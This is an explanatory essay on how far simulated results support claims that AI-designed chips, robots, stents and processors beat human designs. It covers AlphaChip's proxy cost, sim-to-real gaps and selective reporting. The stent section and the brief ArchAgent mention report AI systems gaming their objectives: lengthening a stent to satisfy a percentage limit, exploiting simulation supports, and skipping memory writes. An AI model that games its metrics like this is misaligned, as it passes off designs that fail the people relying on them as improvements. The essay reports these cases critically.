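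Goldie and colleagues also point to Google's own products. Google used 10 AlphaChip layouts in its TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in the next generation, Trillium. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* compares AlphaChip's average wirelength with that of layouts by the company's engineers. Goldie and colleagues say AlphaChip's margin over the engineers grew with each generation.

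Markov suggests that Google may be using its own tool on blocks that don't limit a chip's speed. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd because TPUs are a multi-billion-dollar project, and they say it took a long time to win the TPU team's trust. They are probably right that the team wouldn't accept clearly worse layouts. But the team's decision to use the tool doesn't show whether a well-tuned conventional program could have done as well.

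Goldie and colleagues also describe a study from May 2020 in which Google's engineers ranked layouts of 20 TPU blocks without knowing how each had been made. AlphaChip beat one commercial program on 13 blocks and lost on four, and beat another on 15 and lost on one. It also produced the best layout more often than human experts did. This study was better designed than the five-block comparison, but Google hasn't released the layouts or the scores.

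### How the updated assessment answers Google

Cheng and colleagues answered these objections in a much larger version of their study, which a journal accepted in December 2025. This time they started from a pre-trained AlphaChip that Google had released in August 2024. Pre-training helped on a circuit with 532 macros, where training from scratch had failed. On a smaller circuit, it made little difference to how long the agent took to find a good layout.

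The group also tried its own pre-training on flipped and shifted copies of the test circuits, but this worked less well than Google's pre-training. Google could still object that neither was ideal, since it recommends pre-training on blocks specific to the user's application, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip*. An academic group has no large collection of such blocks.

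To address the complaint about computing, Cheng and colleagues increased the number of experience-collecting processes from 26 to 256. They kept eight graphics processors, citing an earlier Google paper that had reported good results with eight. The best check on this decision is a 7 nm version of a small processor called Ariane, because Google has published its own score for it. AlphaChip had a proxy cost of 0.761 on the UCSD group's machines, against 0.787 in Google's run (lower is better). Even without pre-training, it reached 0.772. Too little computing is therefore unlikely to explain AlphaChip's losses.

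The group doubled the training length from 200 rounds to 400 and restarted runs that failed. The agent still failed on some circuits, and two runs with identical settings on the same machine could end differently.

To test newer technologies, Cheng and colleagues added Google's Ariane circuit and ASAP7, a free 7 nm kit for academic research, and their conclusions didn't change. However, Google's Ariane files lack the information needed to evaluate timing, so all the full tests at 7 nm used ASAP7. The group lists no remaining gaps in its answers to Google, which seems too strong a claim. It also left out a newer program that Google now recommends for placing standard cells, because it aimed to test the 2021 method.

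One of the new results favours Google. With the newer code, removing the rough starting positions supplied by commercial software did not worsen the finished layout of Ariane at 7 nm. In 2023, the UCSD group had found that AlphaChip benefited from these positions, and Markov had criticised Google for not disclosing their use.

### Results on nine test cases

The main comparison tested three circuits in each of three technologies (45 nm, 12 nm and 7 nm), for nine cases in total. Simulated annealing had the lowest proxy cost in six. AlphaChip had the lowest in the other three, all on the largest circuit, MemPoolGroup, twice with pre-training and once without. AlphaChip's training directly minimises proxy cost, so this should have been its strongest measure.

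The human layouts came from people at IBM Research, ETH Zurich and UCSD, who took less than 12 hours for each design. Six of the nine cases used the two larger circuits, BlackParrot and MemPoolGroup, and in five of those six the human experts beat pre-trained AlphaChip on the final chip metrics, which commercial software calculates after routing every wire. The experts had far less time than Google's TPU engineers, so if anything they were a weaker baseline than the one in the 2021 paper.

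AlphaChip did better on Ariane, the smallest circuit. At 7 nm its layout needed 14% less wire than the human one, although its total negative slack was worse. By the UCSD group's count, AlphaChip had better total negative slack than simulated annealing in six of the nine cases. But a commercial program from Cadence, another maker of chip design tools, produced the shortest wiring in eight of the nine. Goldie and colleagues had objected to an earlier comparison with this program because the program might have built on their work. Cheng and colleagues reply that versions of the program from before the 2021 paper give similar results on Ariane.

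### A better score and a worse chip

The proxy cost can be badly misleading, as it was for BlackParrot, a four-core processor. The table gives the UCSD group's BlackParrot results at 45 nm, ordered by proxy cost. Lower is better in every column.

| Layout | Proxy cost | Routed wire (m) | Worst negative slack (ps) | Total negative slack (ns) | Power (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | 230 | 3,013 | 4.51 |
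| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.970 | 33.2 | 230 | 1,487 | 4.57 |
| Cadence's program | 1.024 | 23.1 | 144 | 356 | 4.43 |
| AlphaChip, from scratch | 1.057 | 47.8 | 205 | 1,203 | 4.82 |
| RePlAce | 1.151 | 26.9 | 191 | 868 | 4.49 |
| Human expert | 1.263 | 25.9 | 97 | 322 | 4.47 |

Pre-trained AlphaChip achieved a much better (lower) proxy cost than the human expert, 0.970 versus 1.263. But its finished layout had 28% more wire, slightly higher power consumption and more than four times the total negative slack. The latest-arriving signal missed the 1.3 ns clock period target by 0.23 ns in AlphaChip's layout and by about 0.10 ns in the human's, so AlphaChip's chip would have to run at a roughly 9% lower clock speed.

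AlphaChip had a better proxy cost than the human layout in these tests because its layout was less crowded. Its lead came entirely from density, where it scored 0.378 to the human layout's 0.579 after weighting, and congestion, where it scored 0.527 to 0.630 (lower is better). Each of these terms had a weight of 0.5. The third term, wirelength, favoured the human layout, 0.054 to 0.066. But the commercial software routed the human layout without breaking any manufacturing rules, so there was little benefit in avoiding the extra crowding.

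Goldie and colleagues had warned that older technologies might need different weights. That could explain some of the problem at 45 nm, but the same pattern appeared at 7 nm. On the BlackParrot design, AlphaChip again had the better proxy cost (0.908 versus 1.186), but it used 36% more wire and had about four times the total negative slack.

The proxy cost was also misleading for simulated annealing, whose BlackParrot layout had the best score in the table but the worst total slack. The method's six wins on proxy cost are therefore evidence that it optimises well, but only weak evidence that it designs better chips.

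Cheng and colleagues also compared 30 AlphaChip layouts of Ariane at 7 nm, all with fairly low proxy costs. Proxy cost had a rank correlation of 0.40 with routed wirelength and 0.09 with total negative slack. In a random pair of these layouts, the one with the lower proxy cost would have shorter wiring about 70% of the time, but better total negative slack only about 55% of the time.

Goldie and colleagues had criticised a similar analysis in the 2023 version. They said that a weak positive correlation can still be useful in machine learning, and that the UCSD group had excluded most of its own results by considering only low-cost layouts. Excluding high-cost layouts tends to weaken a correlation, but a trained agent mostly produces low-cost layouts, so the proxy needs to rank those correctly.

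### Computing and time

For BlackParrot at 45 nm, pre-trained AlphaChip ran for 64 hours on eight graphics processors and 256 CPU processes. Simulated annealing ran for 11 hours with 80 processes. If one graphics processor counts as ten CPUs, AlphaChip used about 21,500 CPU-hours, 24 times the roughly 900 that simulated annealing used. Cadence's program used fewer than three CPU-hours.

At the cloud prices that Cheng and colleagues quote, the AlphaChip run would cost about $2,100, not counting pre-training, and the annealing run about $36. The group trained AlphaChip for twice as long as Google's instructions suggest, but even half that training would cost far more than annealing. The human layout took less than 12 hours, so it would cost less than the AlphaChip run unless the engineer cost more than about $175 an hour.

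These figures also complicate the 2021 paper's comparison of six hours for AlphaChip with months for people. The TPU engineers spent those months repeatedly laying out and evaluating blocks that went into a real product, while the UCSD group's experts produced one layout of each circuit for a study. AlphaChip's speed advantage over people depends heavily on which of these tasks is used for the comparison.

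### What outsiders still can't check

Google has released AlphaChip's pre-trained network, but not the TPU blocks it learned from, the five test blocks or the engineers' layouts. Markov notes that Google hasn't released the code for its simulated annealing baseline either. He also worries that the pre-training data might include circuits that others use for testing. Such an overlap would have given AlphaChip an unfair advantage, so it can't explain why AlphaChip lost.

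Communications of the ACM asked Google for benchmark results for its article *Updates Spark Uproar*, but the company didn't provide any. Google has some legitimate reasons for secrecy, since modern chip designs are commercially sensitive and software licences commonly forbid publishing comparisons with commercial tools. But neither reason prevents it from running AlphaChip on the UCSD group's public circuits and publishing the layouts.

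Parts of the critics' evidence are also hard to check. Nobody outside Google can check the results of "Stronger Baselines" on TPU blocks. The UCSD group's 12 nm circuits depend on a manufacturer's confidential data, so the group publishes those results only in relative terms. Goldie and colleagues complained in 2024 that they had asked more than ten times for the files behind the 45 nm results without receiving them. Cheng and colleagues now say that all their data and code are public, and that other researchers have replicated their simulated annealing results. Cheng and colleagues' AlphaChip results are harder to reproduce exactly, because AlphaChip's training can vary even with identical settings.

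Both sides' main findings could be true. AlphaChip may work better on TPU blocks than on public circuits, particularly after pre-training on earlier versions of the same blocks. Google's engineers may also run it many times and keep the layouts with the best final metrics, which would avoid much of the harm from a poor proxy. In either case, AlphaChip could be valuable inside Google without being superhuman at chip layout in general. The public tests are strong evidence against the general claim, but much weaker evidence about how AlphaChip performs on Google's own chips.

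The dispute has changed little in 2026. Cheng and colleagues knew of no successful outside reproduction of the 2021 claims as of November 2025, and Google doesn't seem to have replied publicly to their updated assessment. Engineers still compete to lower the proxy cost. In *How team Archgen Ranked First in the HRT (Hudson River Trading) and Partcl Macro Placement Challenge*, the blogger naveenvenkat describes a 2026 contest that ranked entries by their average proxy cost on a set of IBM test circuits. His team won with a score of 0.9507, which doesn't measure how fast the resulting chips would run.

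## Simulated and measured performance

The proxy cost used in chip placement is the quickest of several kinds of test. Slower tests come closer to the conditions in which the hardware will work, so engineers run quick tests on many candidates and slower ones on the few that survive. A design can be well ahead of an expert's in a quick test and behind it in a realistic one, as AlphaChip's BlackParrot layouts were. To judge a claim that a design is superior, a reader therefore needs to know which tests it has passed and how often designs that pass a quick test later fail a realistic one.

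### Six kinds of test

The table lists the tests from cheapest to most realistic, using a bracket as the example.

| Test | What engineers do with a bracket | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy metric | Estimate stiffness from a few dimensions | Stress at particular points |
| Fast simulation | Run a coarse stress analysis with simple loads | Permanent bending, slipping bolts |
| High-fidelity simulation | Run a fine analysis that includes bending and slipping | Flaws from printing or machining |
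| Prototype | Build one bracket and load it on a bench | Differences between copies, loads they didn't think of |
| Independent measurement | Send it to a laboratory with no stake in the result | Conditions outside the laboratory's test |
| Field use | Fit brackets to working machines for years | Rare failures |

Fidelity is how closely a simulation reproduces the behaviour of the built object. It can be higher for some properties of an object than for others, as it was for McClelland's telescope brackets.

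More realistic tests don't provide better evidence on every question. A prototype made of the wrong material can show that the parts fit together but not how much load they will bear. A developer who tests a prototype also chooses the conditions and decides what counts as a pass, so the table places independent measurement after prototype testing.

### The probability that a passing design fails

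Nehme, Nam and colleagues at MIT measured how often simulated successes fail in reality. For tests that a design either passes or fails, Nehme, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *RoboBuilder*, define the sim-to-real gap as a conditional probability:

gap = P(the design fails when built | it passed in simulation)

If 100 designs pass in simulation and 34 of them fail when built, the gap is 34%. For a quantity such as speed or strength, the gap is how far the real value falls short of the simulated one.

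The gap depends on the candidates as well as on the simulator. Let g be the share of candidates that would really work, s the share of those that pass in simulation, and f the share of bad candidates that pass by mistake. Then:

gap = (1 − g)f / [gs + (1 − g)f]

Suppose a simulator passes 95% of good designs and 10% of bad ones. If half the candidates are good, about 10% of those that pass will fail when built. If only 2% are good, as on a harder task, about 84% of those that pass will fail, because there are many more bad designs for the simulator to pass by mistake. A developer who finds a small gap between simulated and measured performance on easy tasks can't assume that it will stay small on difficult ones.

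The gap also excludes designs that fail in simulation but would have worked if built. Developers rarely build those, so nobody knows how many there are. These designs are missed opportunities, but they don't make a published claim false.

### The optimiser's curse

A simulator can be right on average and still overestimate the performance of the design it scores highest. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) proved this for decisions in general.

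Suppose a simulator scores several designs. Design i has true performance μᵢ, and its score is Sᵢ = μᵢ + εᵢ, where the error εᵢ averages zero. The designer picks design w, which has the highest score. Design b has the highest true performance.

1. The winner's score is at least as high as b's, so S_w ≥ S_b.
2. Averaging over the errors gives E[S_w] ≥ E[S_b] = μ_b.
3. No design is truly better than b, so μ_b ≥ E[μ_w].

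Together these give E[S_w] ≥ E[μ_w], so on average the winner's score is at least as high as its true performance. The two averages are equal only if the truly best design always wins. The proof doesn't require the errors to be independent or normally distributed.

How large the effect is depends on the errors. If all n designs are equally good, and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the winner's expected overrating is σ × M(n). Here M(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard bell curve:

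M(n) = ∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

In this formula, φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x and Φ(x) is the probability of a draw below x. The term n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ is the probability density for one of the n draws landing at x and the others falling below it. M(n) is 0.85 for 3 designs, 1.54 for 10, 2.51 for 100 and 3.85 for 10,000.

If an AI system generates 100 equally good designs and a simulator scores them with errors that have a standard deviation of 5%, the top-scoring design will appear about 2.51 × 5% = 12.5% better than it is. If an expert submits one design that is just as good, and the simulator scores it once, the firm will on average report that its AI system beat the expert by 12.5%. If the expert had also picked the best of 10 designs, this false margin would shrink to about 5%, which is another reason to match the number of attempts.

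Cutting the number of candidates from 10,000 to 100 reduces the overrating only from about 19% to 12.5%, whereas halving the simulator's error halves the overrating for any number of candidates.

Real candidates aren't equally good, and the expected disappointment shrinks as their true values move further apart. This still holds in the new figures that Smith and Winkler (2007) give in a correction to their paper. Suppose true performance varies between designs with a standard deviation of 5%, the same as the simulator's errors. The best-scoring of 100 designs will then appear about 17.7% better than the average candidate. Half of that lead, nearly 9%, will be real, and the other half will come from simulator error. The real share of the lead is τ²/(τ² + σ²), where τ is the standard deviation of true performance and σ is that of the simulator's errors.

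Scaling down the winner's lead in this way is a simple Bayesian correction. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, traces the term to the 2006 paper and notes that both that paper and a similar article from a year later use hierarchical Bayesian analysis. But to apply the correction, a designer has to know how large the simulator's errors are, and often doesn't. It is safer to retest the winner with a method whose errors are unrelated to the first test's, and to report only the second score. Rerunning the same simulation with the same inputs usually reproduces the same error.

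### Errors that designs share

A simulator's errors usually aren't independent, because it applies the same physics to every candidate. If the errors for any two designs have a correlation of ρ, the overrating from picking the winner falls to σ × √(1 − ρ) × M(n). With a correlation of 0.8, the 12.5% in the example becomes 5.6%.

However, the shared part of the error remains. If a simulator gives tyres too much grip, it overrates every wheeled robot, and testing more robots in it will never reveal the mistake. The shared error mostly cancels out when a designer compares two similar designs in the same simulator, but not when they compare a simulated score with a fixed requirement, such as climbing a wall, or with a rival's measured performance.

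Simulator errors that affect only designs of a particular kind are the most dangerous in a long search. For example, a simulator that underestimates friction in gears will overrate designs with many gears, so an optimiser that keeps modifying its highest-scoring candidates will add gears. In the bell-curve model errors are random, but here the search moves systematically towards designs that the simulator overrates.

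Karl Sims encountered this problem early, in *Evolving Virtual Creatures* (1994), when he used simulated evolution to develop bodies and controllers for swimming, walking and jumping. Creatures could reach high speeds on land by falling over, so Sims let each one settle on the ground before he measured it. He also warned that evolution would exploit any bug that leaked energy into the simulation, even rounding errors. The ArchAgent cache policy that gained speed by skipping writes to memory is a recent case of the same problem in chip design.

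### RoboBuilder's 135 robots

RoboBuilder is the best available evidence on how AI-generated machines perform when people build them. Nehme and colleagues gave four AI coding agents a stock of about 3,000 construction-brick parts, including motors, gears, wheels and chains. The agents ran on Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Each agent had to design robots to cross ten obstacles, such as a wall, a gap, a rope and a seesaw, at three levels of difficulty. It also wrote a timed sequence of motor commands for each robot. The robots had no sensors, so they couldn't react if a wheel slipped.

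An agent had 30 simulations for each task. If it failed, it got 30 more and could design one 3D-printed part. To pass, a robot had to reach the goal in time and stay upright for five seconds, from the planned start and from two slightly disturbed ones. The researchers then built every design that passed one of these tasks and gave it up to three tries on a real course, counting it as a success if any try reached the goal. They built 135 robots by hand, including prototypes and redesigns, in an estimated 240 hours. The agents ran 16,427 simulations.

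The first version of the simulator used public data about the parts. Fifteen early designs passed in simulation, but none crossed the real course in 44 tries. Tyres slipped, long frames sagged, joints pulled apart and gears slid out of mesh. One kind of pin gave way at a torque of about 4.5 newton-millimetres, while the simulator had assumed it would hold 24.5.

All 15 designs failed, as one would expect from a shared error. If each had independently had an even chance of working, the probability of all 15 failing would have been about 1 in 33,000. More candidates wouldn't have helped, because the simulator was wrong about the materials they all used.

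Opus 5.5 then corrected the simulator. It asked the researchers for bench measurements, compared videos of the real runs with the simulated ones, and added effects such as joints that peel apart and batteries that sag under load. The corrected version predicted the outcome of 35 of 38 filmed runs, including nine of the ten set aside for validation. Those ten weren't a fully held-out test, since they also guided which changes the agent kept. The 86 designs that the agents produced afterwards are a better test:

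| Difficulty | Tasks attempted | Passed in simulation | Crossed the real course | Share of passes that held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 40 | 39 | 30 | 77% |
| Level 2 | 40 | 28 | 19 | 68% |
| Level 3 | 40 | 19 | 8 | 42% |
| All | 120 | 86 | 57 | 66% |

The sim-to-real gap was therefore 34% overall and 58% at level 3, the hardest. The level 3 figure rests on only 19 designs, so the true share of simulated passes that also succeed in physical tests at that level could be anywhere from roughly 23% to 64%. The formula for the gap predicts a larger gap on harder tasks when workable designs are scarce. Harder obstacles also leave less room for a slightly crooked wheel or a late start, and the study doesn't separate these explanations.

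At level 3, the agents passed 48% of the tasks in simulation but produced a working robot for only 20% of all tasks. A developer who accurately reported only the simulated results would therefore give a success rate more than twice the rate of producing working robots.

The improvement from none of 15 designs to 57 of 86 is far too large to be luck, and the researchers had found specific faults in the old simulator that explain the early failures. But the two groups contain different designs, so the comparison isn't a controlled measurement of how much the corrections helped.

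#### Redesign after a filmed failure

Eighteen designs at levels 1 and 2 passed in simulation but failed on the real course. Nehme and colleagues sent each failed design back to the agent responsible, with videos of the robot's attempts. The agent wrote down what had gone wrong. It could also make a small correction to its own copy of the simulator, but only if the correction made the failed design fail in simulation too. It then designed a new robot, which had to pass the usual test and at least three of five further simulations with varied conditions.

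In one case, Opus 5.5 designed a robot with spoked wheels to cross a row of bumps, but the real robot got stuck with its wheels spinning against a ridge. The agent lowered the simulation's friction coefficient for hard plastic on the bumps from 0.39 to 0.30, and the simulated robot then got stuck too. Its next design used a slower, stronger drive and wheels shaped partly like legs, and it crossed the real course.

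One round of redesign turned 13 of the 18 failures into successes, raising the share of simulated passes that held at levels 1 and 2 from 73% to 93%. Four of the redesigned robots still failed, and in the remaining case the agent found no redesign that passed the simulated tests.

It is unclear how much the videos contributed. The agents recovered from 72% of the failures, about the same as the 73% success rate of their original designs for the same two levels, so some of the improvement would probably have come from any second attempt. But the agents had already failed at these tasks, so the tasks were presumably harder than average. Testing another group of agents that redesigned without the videos could settle this. Nehme and colleagues also note that the agents redesigned for a course on which they had just watched a failure, so the 93% measures recovery and not how often a new design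 will work the first time.

#### What the robots leave open

Agents also had to make their robots as light or as fast as possible in simulation, with 50 new simulations for each request. The median lightest design weighed between 52% and 70% as much as the same agent's original, depending on the agent, and the median fastest one took between 22% and 58% as long. Nobody built these versions, and the 66% figure shouldn't be applied to them, because an optimiser that removes all the weight a robot can lose in simulation is likely to remove some that a real robot needs.

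Simulation can also underestimate performance. In a separate task, each agent designed one robot to cross all ten level-1 obstacles. Two of the four robots crossed five obstacles in simulation and six in reality. The other two crossed one fewer in reality than in simulation.

The researchers judged the real runs themselves, but from videos that they are releasing with the designs. The study had no human designers, which is a larger problem for any claim of superiority. The agents competed with random search and a genetic algorithm, which passed none of the tasks when given the full range of parts and the same 30 simulations as the agents. The agents' designs were also much more varied than the searches'. Nehme and colleagues say these searches were "not the strongest possible". The study has no evidence on whether an experienced hobbyist with the same parts would have crossed more obstacles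 than any of the agents.

### A stent in two simulations

Building 135 small robots is feasible, but a prototype medical implant is much more expensive. Starostina, Hermann and colleagues had an AI system redesign a stent, a small mesh tube that holds a blood vessel open. They checked one of its designs in a second, more realistic simulation but did not make a physical stent.

In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts with more than a thousand CAD parameters*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to redesign a magnesium stent to reduce the strain in its crowns, the curved ends of its zigzag struts. A surgeon inserts the stent in a narrow state and expands it with a balloon, which bends the metal most at the crowns and can crack it there. They scored designs by the 90th percentile of the strain across the stent's 60 crowns. The new stent had to be as wide inside after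 expansion as the original, shorten no more and use no more metal, within small tolerances.

The model could set about 1,650 values in the stent's geometry. It had 15 simulations, including one of the original design, and each took about two hours. It lowered the score by 32%, from 0.1604 to 0.1085, for about $19 in model fees. Three quarters of that reduction came from its first three designs.

The same study includes a direct measurement of the optimiser's curse. The researchers rebuilt four of the best designs with struts a thousandth of a millimetre thinner, which should have lowered the strain very slightly. All four scored worse, by 0.0008 to 0.0031, because each had won a search and its original score had benefited from a little luck in how the software divided the shape into pieces. The differences are at most 2% of the original stent's strain, so the curse explains hardly any of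 the 32%. Luck had little effect because there were only 14 new designs and the solver was accurate.

#### Comparison with an industrial optimiser

Tosca, a commercial shape optimiser given the same original design and number of simulations, lowered the score by 10%. It reached that result by its third simulation and never improved on it. The comparison favours the AI system in several ways. Tosca moves points on the surface of the existing shape, so it couldn't lengthen the stent's straight sections as GPT-6 Astra did. It also minimised the highest stress on the surfaces it could move, rather than the score itself, and it ran with standard settings. Starostina and colleagues tried two set-ups closer to their own score, and neither beat the original design, but they accept that an expert "might well succeed" with a different set-up.

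Tosca's run also improved its target without improving the design. The target fell by 39%, but the crown score stayed between 0.146 and 0.155 after the third simulation. The material data ended at a strain of about 0.18, and the simulation held stress constant beyond that. Further strain did not raise the stress, so a target based on stress did not penalise it. Strain built up in patches of metal next to the links and supports, peaking at 0.47. Tosca could not move these patches or count them in its target.

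GPT-6 Astra found weaknesses too. In one trial, the researchers gave it the stent's numbers but removed every description of the physics. It moved a link away from one of the artificial supports that hold the simulated stent in place, which doesn't improve a real stent. In other trials, it made the stent longer, so that the same shortening was a smaller percentage of the length. Starostina and colleagues had to state the limit on shortening in millimetres to close this loophole.

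#### What survived in the fuller model

The two-hour simulation leaves out crimping, the step that squeezes the stent onto its balloon before surgery. Crimping bends the crowns in the opposite direction from expansion, and magnesium weakens as the load reverses. Dirk Steglich, a colleague at the same institute, had already developed a model that includes crimping, reversed loads and accumulating damage. That model took 17 hours to run for the original stent and 39 for the redesigned one.

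Steglich ran the fuller model on an earlier GPT-6 Astra design that scored 25% lower than the original in the simple simulation. In the fuller model, the design scored 14% lower, so a little over half of the improvement remained.

The damage results were mixed compared with the strain results. At full expansion, peak damage was 63% lower in the new stent than in the original, but more of the new stent's metal had passed the threshold at which damage starts to spread (8.6% compared with 7.0%). The new stent also needed about 16% more force to crimp, and some neighbouring crowns touched when it was fully crimped. The two-hour simulation couldn't have revealed either crimping problem because it has no crimping step.

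The drop from 25% to 14% probably comes from differences in what the models simulate. It can't be due to random scatter, which is about ten times smaller than the original gain. The models are also based on different magnesium alloys, so the study doesn't show how much of the loss is due to crimping and how much to the alloy. The 32% design was never simulated with the fuller model. If it kept the same share of its gain, the improvement would be about 18%, but one earlier design is too little evidence to support that estimate.

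The original stent comes from an openly published research design, and Starostina and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't a state-of-the-art commercial one. Their result is good evidence that a language model can improve a complicated part with very few simulations. It doesn't show that the new stent is better than one expert stent designers would make, or that it would crack less if it were built.

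### Redwood's measured and projected speed

Redwood, the AI accelerator from the startup Architect Labs, has run on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, but its claimed advantage over an Nvidia product is still a projection. Companies use FPGAs to test a design before paying for custom silicon. An FPGA is good for checking that the logic works, but it usually runs a design much more slowly than a custom chip would, so it is a poor test of final speed or power use.

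*ИИ сам спроектировал чип для ИИ*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives the figures for Qwen3 0.6B, a small language model. Speed is in tokens, the word fragments that the model produces.

| | Clock speed | Tokens per second | Power | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood on an FPGA | 250 MHz | 12.1 | not given | Measured |
| Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano | 1,020 MHz | 28 | 2.59 W | Measured |
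| Redwood in 8 nm silicon | not given | 49 | 1.335 W | Projected |

Redwood's measured speed was less than half that of the Jetson. Its projected speed is 1.75 times the Jetson's at about half the power, which would give it 3.4 times the performance per watt. *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA’s Jetson Orin Nano* (Buntz, 2026) makes clear that this comparison is between a projection and a measured product. *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon* (Peddie) calls the project "a prototype and a projection".

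If Redwood ran at the Jetson's clock speed and did as much work per clock cycle as it does on the FPGA, its speed would be 12.1 × 1,020 / 250 = 49.4, almost exactly the projected figure. Architect Labs may have used a more detailed method that happens to give the same answer. If it did scale by clock speed, the projection assumes that the finished chip can run at about four times the FPGA's clock speed and that its memory can keep up. Chips running language models often spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, and a faster clock doesn't shorten that wait.

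Redwood lost on an FPGA, but it produced about 1.76 times as many tokens per clock cycle as the Jetson, which is a real measurement and the best evidence in its favour. The FPGA also tested whether the circuits worked. According to the iXBT article, no errors appeared in the first version moved from simulation to the FPGA. That is impressive for a design an AI system produced in under two weeks, if the company's account is accurate.

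But the power figure has no such support in the published numbers, and errors in the projection method don't cancel in the comparison because they affect only Redwood's score, not the Jetson's. If the method is 20% too optimistic, Redwood's speed advantage would fall from 1.75 times to about 1.46 times, and it would disappear if the method were 75% too optimistic. Comparing projections for both chips would remove some of this error. Architect Labs could also check its method by predicting the speed of an existing chip from an FPGA version.

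Manufacturing Redwood would be a much better test. The circuits that OpenAI's models changed in Jalapeño were tested this way, and they worked in finished chips. Architect Labs told reporters that it is preparing a version of Redwood for the manufacturer TSMC. The published projection of 49 tokens per second is for a Samsung process, so a successful TSMC chip would not directly confirm it, but would let someone outside the company measure Redwood and the Jetson side by side.

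## Selective reporting of successes

Even a real success, with hardware that was built and measured properly, can mislead readers about how good the AI system is, because developers choose which successes to publish. They often don't report how many attempts or tasks those successes came from.

### Ten attempts against one

Suppose an AI system and an expert are equally good at designing brackets. Their bracket weights both follow the bell curve used earlier for skilled designers, with an average of 780 g and a standard deviation of 30 g, and every bracket meets the requirements. The expert submits one bracket. The AI system designs ten, and its developer submits the lightest.

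Each of the eleven brackets is equally likely to be the lightest. The AI system designed ten of them, so it wins 10 times in 11, or 91% of the time. In general, a side with m attempts beats an equally good side with n attempts with probability m/(m + n). The lightest of the AI's ten brackets weighs about 734 g on average, 6% less than the expert's.

Weighing the bracket again won't reveal the problem, because the bracket really is lighter, even though the AI isn't a better designer. If the expert also submitted the best of ten attempts, or the AI submitted its first, each would win half the time.

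Reporting only the best of ten attempts can even make a worse designer look better. If the AI's brackets averaged 810 g, a single one would beat the expert's only about 24% of the time, but the best of ten would beat it about 68% of the time.

Attempts at the same task often succeed or fail together, so extra attempts help less than they would if each were independent. *Can It Actually Work?* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduced FunCADBench, a set of 46 tasks in which language models design working mechanisms such as clamps, locks and alarm clocks. One model, Grok 4.6, made eight separate attempts at each task and succeeded in 129 of 368 attempts (35%), or about 16 tasks per round. Counting a task as solved if any of the eight attempts worked raises the total to 24 of 46 (52%). If every attempt had an independent 35% chance of success, the total would have been about 45, but the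 model failed all eight attempts at 22 of the tasks. It solved seven tasks every time.

When each attempt could use the records of earlier ones, Grok completed 36 tasks. Most of that extra gain probably comes from a real ability to learn rather than luck.

### Choosing the tasks afterwards

Giving both sides the same number of attempts doesn't help if the developer picks the tasks after seeing the results. Suppose the equally good AI and expert each design 20 brackets, one per specification. The AI should win about ten times. If the developer publishes only the AI's largest win, the AI's bracket will on average be about 79 g lighter than the expert's, an apparent advantage of 10%.

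Developers can avoid selective reporting by naming the tasks in advance or using tasks that other people chose, as Gupta and colleagues did with SPEC 2006.

Readers can get a biased picture even if no developer hides anything. If 20 companies each run one fair comparison, 10 might win and publish while the other 10 move on and publish nothing. Readers would then see 10 wins and no losses. Something like this may have happened with the neural-network solvers that McGreivy and Hakim reviewed, since nearly all the articles claimed a win. OpenAI's evaluation of its models on processor design sets a better example by including failed runs in its averages.

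### Frostbite's tuned and held-out results

A developer can also tune a design on the same cases later used to test it. This is especially risky for processors, because a change that speeds up one program may not speed up another.

In November 2026, Architect Labs, the startup behind Redwood, announced a CPU called Frostbite. The company says its AI systems designed everything from the instruction set to the physical layout. Frostbite turns a program into a network of nodes and computes by rewriting pairs of them, and it can process many pairs at the same time. Downing describes an example in which a small chess puzzle breaks into 3,183 operations, but the longest chain that must run in order has only 262, so on average about 12 operations are ready to run at each step.

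Architect Labs compared a cluster of four Frostbite processing units with a conventional processor core on 25 programs. In simulations of a 7 nm design, the cluster's performance per watt was 4.59 times the core's. The ratio was 6.02 on the 10 programs that the AI agents had used to tune the design and 3.83 on the 15 held-out programs.

Architect Labs deserves credit for separating these results, since it could have announced only the sixfold advantage it found on ten programs. It also published both its worst held-out result, 1.15 on a recursive Fibonacci program, and its best, 23.12 on two-dimensional convolution, an image-processing operation. All the averages are geometric means, which limit the influence of extreme values. Without the convolution result, the other 14 held-out programs would still average about 3.4, compared with 3.83 for all 15.

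The headline figure of 4.59 includes both programs used for tuning and held-out programs, so 3.83 is a better guide to how Frostbite would perform on a new program of a similar kind.

#### How much the tuning explains

The agents had many chances to fit the design to the ten tuning programs. According to *В 4,6 раза эффективнее обычного процессора* (2026), an iXBT article, they considered 58 proposals in four search rounds and kept 37. They measured each change's power use before accepting or rejecting it, so they were more likely to keep changes that happened to suit those programs.

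But the drop from 6.02 to 3.83 may not be entirely due to tuning, because the two groups contain different programs. The held-out results vary so widely that random groups of 10 and 15 programs would show a gap this large about one time in five, assuming the results follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Architect Labs could check by running the version from before the 37 changes on all 25 programs. If the changes helped the ten tuning programs much more than the other 15, tuning would be the likely explanation.

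The 15 programs can also be used for only one test. If the agents revise Frostbite in response to the results, the company will need new programs to evaluate the next version. Downing reports that it plans to use SPEC and PARSEC, two popular benchmark collections.

#### The choice of programs and opponent

Holding test programs back prevents a developer from tuning its design to them, but the developer can still pick programs that suit the design. Hardwareluxx's *Frostbite* reports that Architect Labs' team set the target programs and the scoring criteria. Frostbite does best on programs with many operations that can run at once, and IlSoftware.it's *Frostbite, nuova CPU promette 4,59 volte più efficienza* notes that its lead shrinks when steps must follow a stricter order. Its average lead therefore depends heavily on the mix of programs tested. Hardwareluxx thinks the most plausible first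 use is a specialised processor for highly parallel work, although Architect Labs presents Frostbite as a general-purpose CPU.

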